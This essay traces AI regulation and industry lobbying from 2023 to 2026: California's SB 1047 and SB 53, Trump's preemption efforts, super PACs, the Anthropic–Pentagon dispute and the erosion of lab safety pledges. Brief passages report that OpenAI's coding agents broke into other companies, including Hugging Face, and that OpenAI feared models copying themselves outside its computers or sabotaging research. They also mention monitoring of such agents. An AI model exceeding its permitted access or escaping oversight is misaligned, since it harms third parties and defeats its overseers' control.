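Anthropic asked for most of those amendments. In July, it offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, mainly by replacing "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. The original bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue safety guidance, and would have let the attorney general penalise a company for poor precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic preferred to let each company choose its own precautions and face a lawsuit if those precautions failed.

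Anthropic thought that nobody yet knew the best precautions, so officials would probably write the wrong ones into law. Deterrence, however, works only if the company survives to pay and the damage is small enough to compensate. A lab worth $20 billion has no more financial reason to avoid a $2 trillion disaster than a $20 billion disaster, because either would bankrupt it.

Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and limited how it could be enforced before harm occurred. On the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had wanted. Amodei thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but he was not certain.

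Amodei valued the bill mainly because it would force companies to be honest. Several labs had published safety frameworks, which list the precautions required for different dangerous capabilities, but no law prevented a lab from misleading the public about whether it followed its own framework. He expected serious misuse of AI in biology or hacking to become possible within one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. He still worried about vague rules for auditors, the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, and short deadlines for reporting incidents. He also criticised the bill's supporters for paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

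In that letter, Amodei answered Kwon's better than Wiener did. He agreed that national security was in theory a federal matter, but he was unwilling to wait for federal action that might never come. Some safety advocates thought Anthropic had weakened the bill for its own convenience, and the company's changes did not win over Google, Meta or OpenAI.

### Newsom's veto

The State Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

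In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He mainly objected that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that people might feel falsely secure if the law did not cover them. He also complained that large models would face strict standards even when people used them for basic tasks.

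He was right that a fairly cheap model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. But that is a reason to cover more models, which the companies asking for a veto did not want. The complaint about basic tasks is weaker, because the same model can write emails for one customer and help another break into a bank, and developers cannot know in advance which customers they will get.

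Newsom said California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month and promised to work with experts on another attempt. He was also counting on guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, one of the testing bodies that came out of the Bletchley summit.

### "Little Tech" and Donald Trump

Some investors had already decided to change the federal government instead. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. They promised to back politicians who supported start-ups, oppose those who were against them, and work with those in between.

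Andreessen and Horowitz argued that successful start-ups grow into dominant companies, which then use their political influence to obtain rules that new competitors cannot meet. They said the resulting monopolies have little reason to improve, so productivity and living standards stagnate, and people begin to fight over what they already have. They pointed out that productivity has grown more slowly than it did before the 1970s, but they didn't estimate how much of the slowdown came from regulation. Their firm also had a financial interest in larger companies, since it had bought shares in OpenAI and xAI.

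Eleven days later, the two men endorsed Trump on a podcast. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) lists taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as their reasons. Andreessen called a proposed 25 per cent tax on the unrealised gains of people worth more than $100 million "the final straw". A founder whose shares were valued at $200 million, almost all of it gain, could owe nearly $50 million on shares that are hard to sell. The Treasury's plan would have let people with mostly illiquid wealth put off much of the payment, but investors still hated the proposal.

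Andreessen said that Biden's executive order would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel like that of the oil producers. He also said White House officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had once classified nuclear physics. The first claim was exaggerated, since the order's reporting rule probably covered no model then on sale. The second relies on the two investors' account of their meeting with the officials. If taxes were what finally turned the investors towards Trump, AI regulation was only part of the reason.

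Other investors were also moving toward Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that David Sacks hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that raised $12 million for him. Musk endorsed Trump in July, and Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz would also donate. After the election, Broadband Breakfast's *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0* advised readers who wanted to know how Trump would govern to study Andreessen and Horowitz's essay before anything his campaign had written.

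Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed a new order that called for an AI Action Plan to secure American dominance. He also appointed Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

Vice-President JD Vance explained the new approach on 11 February at a summit in Paris, a successor to Bletchley. But Vance told the other governments he had come to talk about opportunity and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would mainly protect those companies. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. In June the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

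### What the companies asked for in March 2025

The White House invited comments on the Action Plan and received more than 8,700, according to TechTarget. The companies were writing to a government that wanted to hear about dominance, so their specific requests are better evidence of what they believed than their tone is.

OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs asked for a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership with the federal government (Lehane, 2025). Companies that joined would share information about their models and the risks. In return they would get help with security, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the safety of frontier models. Lehane named SB 1047 as an example of such a law, although Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

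OpenAI's position changed most on whether federal rules should be binding. Kwon had told Wiener in 2024 that AI needed federal regulation. Lehane also wanted a single federal approach, but under his proposal labs could have chosen whether to join, and those that did could have escaped state safety rules without accepting any binding duty. Lehane wrote that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be accountable if they failed to, but he did not explain how this fitted with a voluntary scheme.

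Google asked the federal government to override what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI. It also objected to making developers liable for what customers did with their models, and to export controls that it thought put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. Meta focused on protecting open models, which it presented as a way for American technology to spread before China's did. Google, Meta and OpenAI all wanted to keep training on copyrighted material.

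Anthropic (2025) used the language of American dominance too, but asked for more from the government:

- It wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and give federal staff the computers and secure facilities they needed to test powerful models.
- It wrote that if tests showed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers to test for them.
- It asked for tighter controls on AI chips, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed to sell in China within the existing rules.
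- It asked for 50 gigawatts of new electrical power for AI by 2027.

The last request would have helped Anthropic commercially as much as anyone. Anthropic was already warning that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at parts of biological weapons work, and it expected far more powerful systems by late 2026 or 2027. OpenAI also believed it was close to AGI, but the companies disagreed over whether anyone should be required to test such systems.

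When the Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic praised its support for safety testing and faster building of data centres, but still wanted transparency standards and stricter export controls.

### Altman's second testimony

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. The chairman, Ted Cruz, had called the hearing to discuss how to win the AI race. Altman said that different rules in every state would be a serious burden, and asked for one "light-touch" federal framework. When asked about requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models, he called the idea disastrous.

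Sam Altman's later opposition to requiring government approval for AI models conflicts with his 2023 request for a licensing agency, since a licence is a form of approval. By 2025 OpenAI's models were much more capable, which by his earlier reasoning should have strengthened the case for licences.

Altman may have sincerely changed his mind. OpenAI had released several generations of models without a catastrophe, and an agency that took a year over each application would have fallen far behind the technology. But OpenAI also had more to lose. In January 2025 Altman had stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, which depended on quick permits and a cooperative government. His testimony in both 2023 and 2025 also matched what most of the senators wanted to hear.

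### The China argument

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 could reason through problems step by step almost as well as OpenAI's best public model, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research or the price of the chips. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

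OpenAI's comment to the White House made the argument against rules in its fullest form:

1. America is ahead of China in AI, but its lead is small and shrinking.
2. State laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones.
3. Such laws therefore slow American labs more and narrow the lead.
4. If China wins, it will spread an authoritarian form of AI.

DeepSeek is good evidence for the first step but poor evidence for the third, because it caught up before the United States had any binding safety rules for frontier models beyond reporting. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Biden's order had not stopped or delayed any releases.

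How much a rule narrows the lead also depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose American labs are six months ahead. If a law adds two weeks of tests before each release, and research continues in the meantime, their lead in released models falls to about five and a half months and stays there. A rule that slows research itself by 10 per cent would shrink the lead by 2.4 months over two years, and the lead would keep shrinking after that. Licences that stop training might slow research in this way, but a duty to publish a safety plan almost certainly would not.

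Anthropic, by contrast, saw R1 as a reason for the government to test both foreign and American models and to reduce chip sales to China. When Anthropic's staff tested R1, it answered most of their questions about biological weapons, even when they made a malicious purpose obvious.

Chips are the hardest part of the China argument to reconcile with the administration's conduct. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling H20 chips to China without a licence. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent. In January 2026 Amodei compared allowing these sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

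Sacks and Nvidia had a serious argument for selling chips to China. If Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, they will buy from Huawei, China's main chip designer, which will then improve faster and sell to the rest of the world. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, so the sales may have helped China less than critics feared. But most labs say they are limited by computing power, which chips provide directly. A government that believes America can sell China advanced chips and still keep its lead in AI therefore cannot easily claim that a Californian disclosure law would endanger that lead.

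OpenAI was more consistent than the administration, since it wanted to keep China among the countries barred from American AI systems. It also asked the government to remove limits on how many chips friendlier countries could buy, which would have made it easier to build data centres abroad.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Two weeks after Altman's testimony, the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. It contained a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Technology companies, their trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz supported the clause.

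Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass with a simple majority only if its contents concern spending or taxes. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would lose access to certain federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Republican governors objected that Washington was taking away their powers, and attorneys general from both parties worried about losing laws against deepfakes and scams. Child-safety groups also opposed the ban.

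Amodei wrote in the New York Times in June that ten years was far too long, because AI might change the world within two. He suggested that Congress instead require developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, and he accepted that such a standard could replace state laws. Anthropic was therefore open to preemption, but opposed removing state laws before there was a federal standard to replace them.

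Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect musicians and children, agreed on a five-year version of the ban, but Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

The senators were less united than the result suggests, because once the compromise had failed, nobody gained by defending the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote is still strong evidence that the industry's most ambitious request was unpopular with Republican politicians as well as Democrats.

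### SB 53

Wiener had meanwhile tried again in California. In June 2025, experts whom Newsom had appointed after his veto recommended that the state focus on transparency. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice. An earlier version had passed the state Senate 37 to 0, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the July hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

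| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish; reasonable care required | Publish and follow |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

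Both bills used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, protected whistleblowers and required reports of serious incidents. But SB 53 was much weaker. For a company that spends $1 billion to train a model, a $1 million fine is 0.1 per cent of the cost.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. OpenAI did not campaign against it as openly as it had against SB 1047, but in August it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they already followed federal or European ones. Trade groups representing Google and Meta opposed the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it became the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from AI.

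OpenAI's treatment of one supporter of SB 53 embarrassed some of its own staff. In October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disclosed that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk, who was suing the company, was secretly funding its critics. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about funding, but messages about a state bill had little to do with funding.

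In December New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, on condition that legislators would bring it closer to California's. Rules in the two largest states to regulate frontier AI had begun to converge, which weakened the complaint about a patchwork of conflicting rules, at least for frontier models.

### Executive Order 14365 and its successors

Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed. Trump then acted alone. In Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December, he:

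- told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court;
- told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones;
- threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them;
- asked his advisers to draft a law that would override state rules but spare those on child safety.

The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress had passed no AI safety statute that SB 53 could conflict with. The threat to funding may be more effective, because a state has to decide whether its AI law is worth risking the money before any court has ruled.

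Musk's company, xAI, joined the campaign by suing two states. In late December 2025 it sued California over a law that required developers to describe their training data. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Musk had supported SB 1047 less than two years earlier. The two laws dealt with other subjects, so he could consistently oppose them and still fear that AI would cause human extinction, but xAI was no longer an ally of state regulators.

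On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI and from punishing developers when other people use their models to break the law. States could keep general laws on fraud and child protection. The White House also opposed creating a new agency. These proposals would leave frontier developers with few binding duties, because they would block state laws that regulate development, such as California's SB 53.

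A draft bill followed in the House in June. The main questions were still what Congress would offer in exchange for taking power from the states, and how long it would keep that power. The three-year ban that Doug Fiefia criticised would block new state rules for less than a third as long as the ban the Senate had rejected.

### Lobbyists and super PACs

The AI companies greatly increased their spending on lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic's spending grew from $280,000 to slightly more than OpenAI's. The specialised AI labs still spent little by the standards of large technology companies. Meta spent over $26 million in 2025, though that covered all its interests.

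Much larger sums went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main donors were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

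Meta set up its own committees for state elections and had put about $65 million into them by early 2026. On the other side, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to support candidates who favour AI safeguards and export controls. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

Leading the Future and Meta had therefore gathered about $190 million between them, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. Public First Action also had other donors and hoped to raise at least $50 million, but if it raised $50 million, its opponents would still have had nearly four times as much.

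Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI said it did not fund super PACs itself, so his donations are only indirect evidence of the company's position. OpenAI did fund at least one campaign, pledging $10 million to a coalition for children's safety in California after proposing a ballot measure to compete with a stricter one from the advocacy group Common Sense Media.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed over an Illinois bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability for mass deaths or enormous financial losses if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm deliberately or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it. In 2024 Amodei had wanted liability to be the main incentive for companies to be careful, and the bill would have largely removed that incentive by protecting companies that were merely careless.

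### Six positions compared

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable models | Voluntary federal partnership; protection from state safety laws | One national framework; limits on liability |
| Anthropic | Government testing; no licences yet | Supports SB 53; opposes the ten-year moratorium | Federal transparency law; funds candidates who want safeguards |
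| Google | Existing regulators rather than a new AI agency | Federal override of state rules on frontier AI | One national framework |
| Meta | Voluntary commitments; freedom to publish weights | Protection for open models; super PACs against state rules | About $65 million committed to state elections |
| xAI | Musk signs the pause letter and wants a regulator | Sues California over training data | Suing Colorado over AI discrimination |
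| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposes rules for AI development | Supports the moratorium | A main funder of Leading the Future |

Only OpenAI and Musk clearly reversed their positions. Google opposed regulation more insistently than before, but it had never wanted a powerful AI regulator. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz held much the same views in 2026 as in 2023, but by 2026 the president agreed with them. Much of the industry's apparent change in position came from companies that had always disliked regulation and now had more influence.

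The table makes Anthropic look like a convert to regulation partly because the bills changed. Anthropic consistently preferred rules requiring disclosure to rules requiring permission, and SB 53 was much closer to what it had requested in July 2024 than the first version of SB 1047 was.

### Anthropic against the administration

Anthropic's support for state laws led to an open quarrel with Sacks. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

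Amodei answered a week later. He listed many policies on which Anthropic agreed with Trump, including faster permits for power plants, and pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The exemption is a strong reply to the charge about start-ups, because a young company would have to become very successful before the main duties applied to it, and by then it could afford to publish a safety plan. Anthropic could still gain if such laws made customers trust it more, but so could any competitor that complied.

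The dispute with the Pentagon hurt Anthropic more. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

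The Pentagon said it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, but argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Amodei replied that existing models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet address what AI could do with data the government can buy legally. He refused to give way by Hegseth's 27 February deadline.

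Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. The label threatened Anthropic's business with every company that works for the Pentagon. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained the same two limits, but OpenAI had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes". After protests from users and employees, OpenAI had to clarify the section on surveillance.

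Anthropic sued the government in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures after finding that officials had probably punished the company for criticising them in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained barred from some defence work.

The lost contract was small for a company with annualized revenue of about $14 billion, but the "supply-chain risk" label could have cost it far more. Anthropic's refusal is therefore better evidence of its priorities than its essays are. Administration officials had argued for deregulation on the grounds that government should not tell AI developers which precautions to take, but they were now punishing a developer for the precautions it had chosen.

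## Did safety work inside the labs decline?

The frontier labs did more safety work in 2026 than in 2019, but probably less in proportion to their spending and the power of their models. They also weakened the promises that might have forced them to stop. The decline is clearest at OpenAI, where most of the people who led work on long-term risks left or changed roles between 2024 and 2026.

### GPT-2 as a baseline

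On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the abuses its staff feared, including misleading news, impersonation and mass-produced spam. OpenAI released a much smaller model and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

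Many researchers thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language, some of whom said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. An essay in The Gradient argued that withholding the model did nothing for safety and would hold back research. People who worked on AI policy were more favourable, according to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. They doubted that GPT-2 was especially dangerous but welcomed the attempt to set a norm before a dangerous model arrived.

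The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI released larger versions of the model in May and August, and the full version in November. By then several researchers had copied all or part of the work, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The episode is an imperfect baseline because OpenAI had so little to lose by being cautious. It was still a non-profit with nothing to sell, and it set up its for-profit company the following month. It had much more to lose by holding back a model once customers and investors were waiting for it. All seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement had left OpenAI by the end of 2024, three of them to found Anthropic.

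### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. One said OpenAI never explained how to count that figure. It could have meant equal amounts each year, or very little for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth.

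Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of its computing would have shrunk quickly. In a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, it would have owed the team 20. If it then used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, it would have used 4,000 units over the four years. The team's 20 units would have been 0.5 per cent of that total.

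Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike described the same shortage under his own name. The shortage is the strongest single piece of evidence that safety lost priority inside a lab, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount of computing power and apparently provided far less.

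### Who left, and why

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that summer that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI had gone. The changes among their leaders continued:

- **July 2024:** OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of its Preparedness team, to research on AI reasoning. The team tested models for catastrophic risks.
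- **August 2024:** John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over alignment research, left for Anthropic.
- **October 2024:** OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, and the team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left.
- **November 2024:** Lilian Weng, who led work on the safety of OpenAI's products, left.
- **April 2025:** Madry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, disclosed that he had given up the job some weeks earlier.

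Not all of them were protesting. Candela wanted to do hands-on work again and became an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still work on safety, NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported. Brundage thought he could do more good from outside and wanted to be less biased. But he also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*.

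Some people who left may also have held back criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

Leike also went to Anthropic, so the industry kept much of the expertise that OpenAI lost. In early 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness from Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September drew far more attention.

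### Less time for tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI responded that automation had made its tests more efficient.

The answer is partly convincing, since a computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight. But automated tests find the dangers somebody has already thought of. Testers need time to find the others, and more time as models take on longer tasks. Someone could judge GPT-2 by reading a few pages of its output, but an agent that works on its own for days is much harder to check in a week.

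The timing of outside tests also matters. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that outside testers finished work on its latest model only after its own staff were using the model widely. This order was reasonable when the main danger came from customers. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same survey that a model with strong hacking skills can be dangerous inside the company too, because it might copy itself to outside computers or sabotage research. OpenAI now has another AI model read the full record of what its coding agents do and report suspicious behaviour, but its agents still broke into other companies in July 2026.

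### Promises to stop

Between 2025 and 2026, the leading labs rewrote the most important parts of their safety frameworks, the ones that require expensive actions such as delaying a model.

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In it, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause lets OpenAI release a model with weaker safeguards than the framework otherwise requires. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

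There is some logic to this, because restricting a tool for making weapons achieves less once a rival has given everyone a similar one. But OpenAI had promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and it now reserved the right to take fewer precautions in response to a rival that had done so.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required the company to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic can now continue training without the safeguards it once considered necessary. It would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief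 science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone.

Anthropic's argument is the same one its founders gave for building AI, and it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. But in 2026 its models were much closer to the point where the pledge would have applied. A promise protects the public very little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. To its credit, Anthropic admitted the change openly, and it might otherwise have kept a promise on paper that it did not intend to honour.

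The new policy also added duties. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models and let outsiders review some of them.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers worried most that each lab now excuses itself if the others are less strict, so the least careful lab can lower the standard for everyone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had set up a durable replacement.

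### What grew

The labs had no safety frameworks before 2023. By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the index had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before 2023, labs also rarely published system cards, which describe a model's abilities, the tests it went through and the dangers its developer found. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their whistleblowing policies, although several companies have treated critics in ways that don't match their policies.

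Outside testing has become routine at the leading labs. OpenAI told the institute that it works with the British and American government testing bodies and with METR, a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI. It gives some testers a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish what they learned before a release, and OpenAI has the final say over its own system cards. METR has said that OpenAI's redactions in one of its reports did not change the conclusions.

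Labs still hold back models, and for better reasons than in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of harms its staff imagined. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, which in tests had found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write programs to exploit them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released a version with safeguards in June. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer and autumn, after attacks by its agents.

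### Two scorecards

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside testers. They then searched what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every question where they found enough evidence.

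The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13 per cent. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than effort. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. Yes-or-no questions also can't detect a decline, because a company "advances AI safety research" whether it employs 15 people to do it or 150. OpenAI therefore still received a high score at the end of the year in which it dissolved Superalignment. Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments.

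The Future of Life Institute has graded companies repeatedly, so its index is more useful for tracking change. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas. The institute converted the grades to numbers, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C, and averaged them. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives the earlier scores.

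| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The top three companies' scores hardly changed, but most of the others' fell. Two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, may account for part of the decline.

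The leaders' overall scores held steady, but their grades in individual areas rose and fell. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B to C+ for risk assessment, the area that covers testing. But Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the edition that covered its dropped pledge, because reviewers still considered its framework the most detailed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. None had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do something dangerous, such as making a weapon.

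The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 pause letter and wants AI development to slow down. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which received the highest grade. The outside panel did the grading, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators.

### Effort in proportion

Nobody outside the labs can calculate what share of their effort goes to safety. The institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave no number, though OpenAI listed eight areas of work and Anthropic named several teams.

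The few available figures suggest how easily a safety team can grow while shrinking as a share of staff. The 30 people Kokotajlo described were about 4 per cent of the roughly 770 people OpenAI employed in late 2023. A company of 4,000 would need about 155 safety researchers to keep the same share. If it had 100, it could truthfully say that its safety team had more than tripled, even though the team's share of the staff would have fallen by more than a third.

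Spending is also hard to compare. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, partly on making society more resilient to AI and partly on health. That is less than 1 per cent of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised from investors that month, but about three times what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023. OpenAI also funds its own safety research but does not publish how much it spends.

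The dangers that safety research has to address have grown along with the labs. In 2019 OpenAI worried about fake news, and by 2026 it was watching for models that might escape from its computers. A lab needs to solve each safety problem only once, so its safety spending would not have to keep pace with its size if the problems stayed the same. But to leave the public better protected, safety research would have had to grow faster than the dangers, and no lab has published figures showing that it did.

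### Three firings at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

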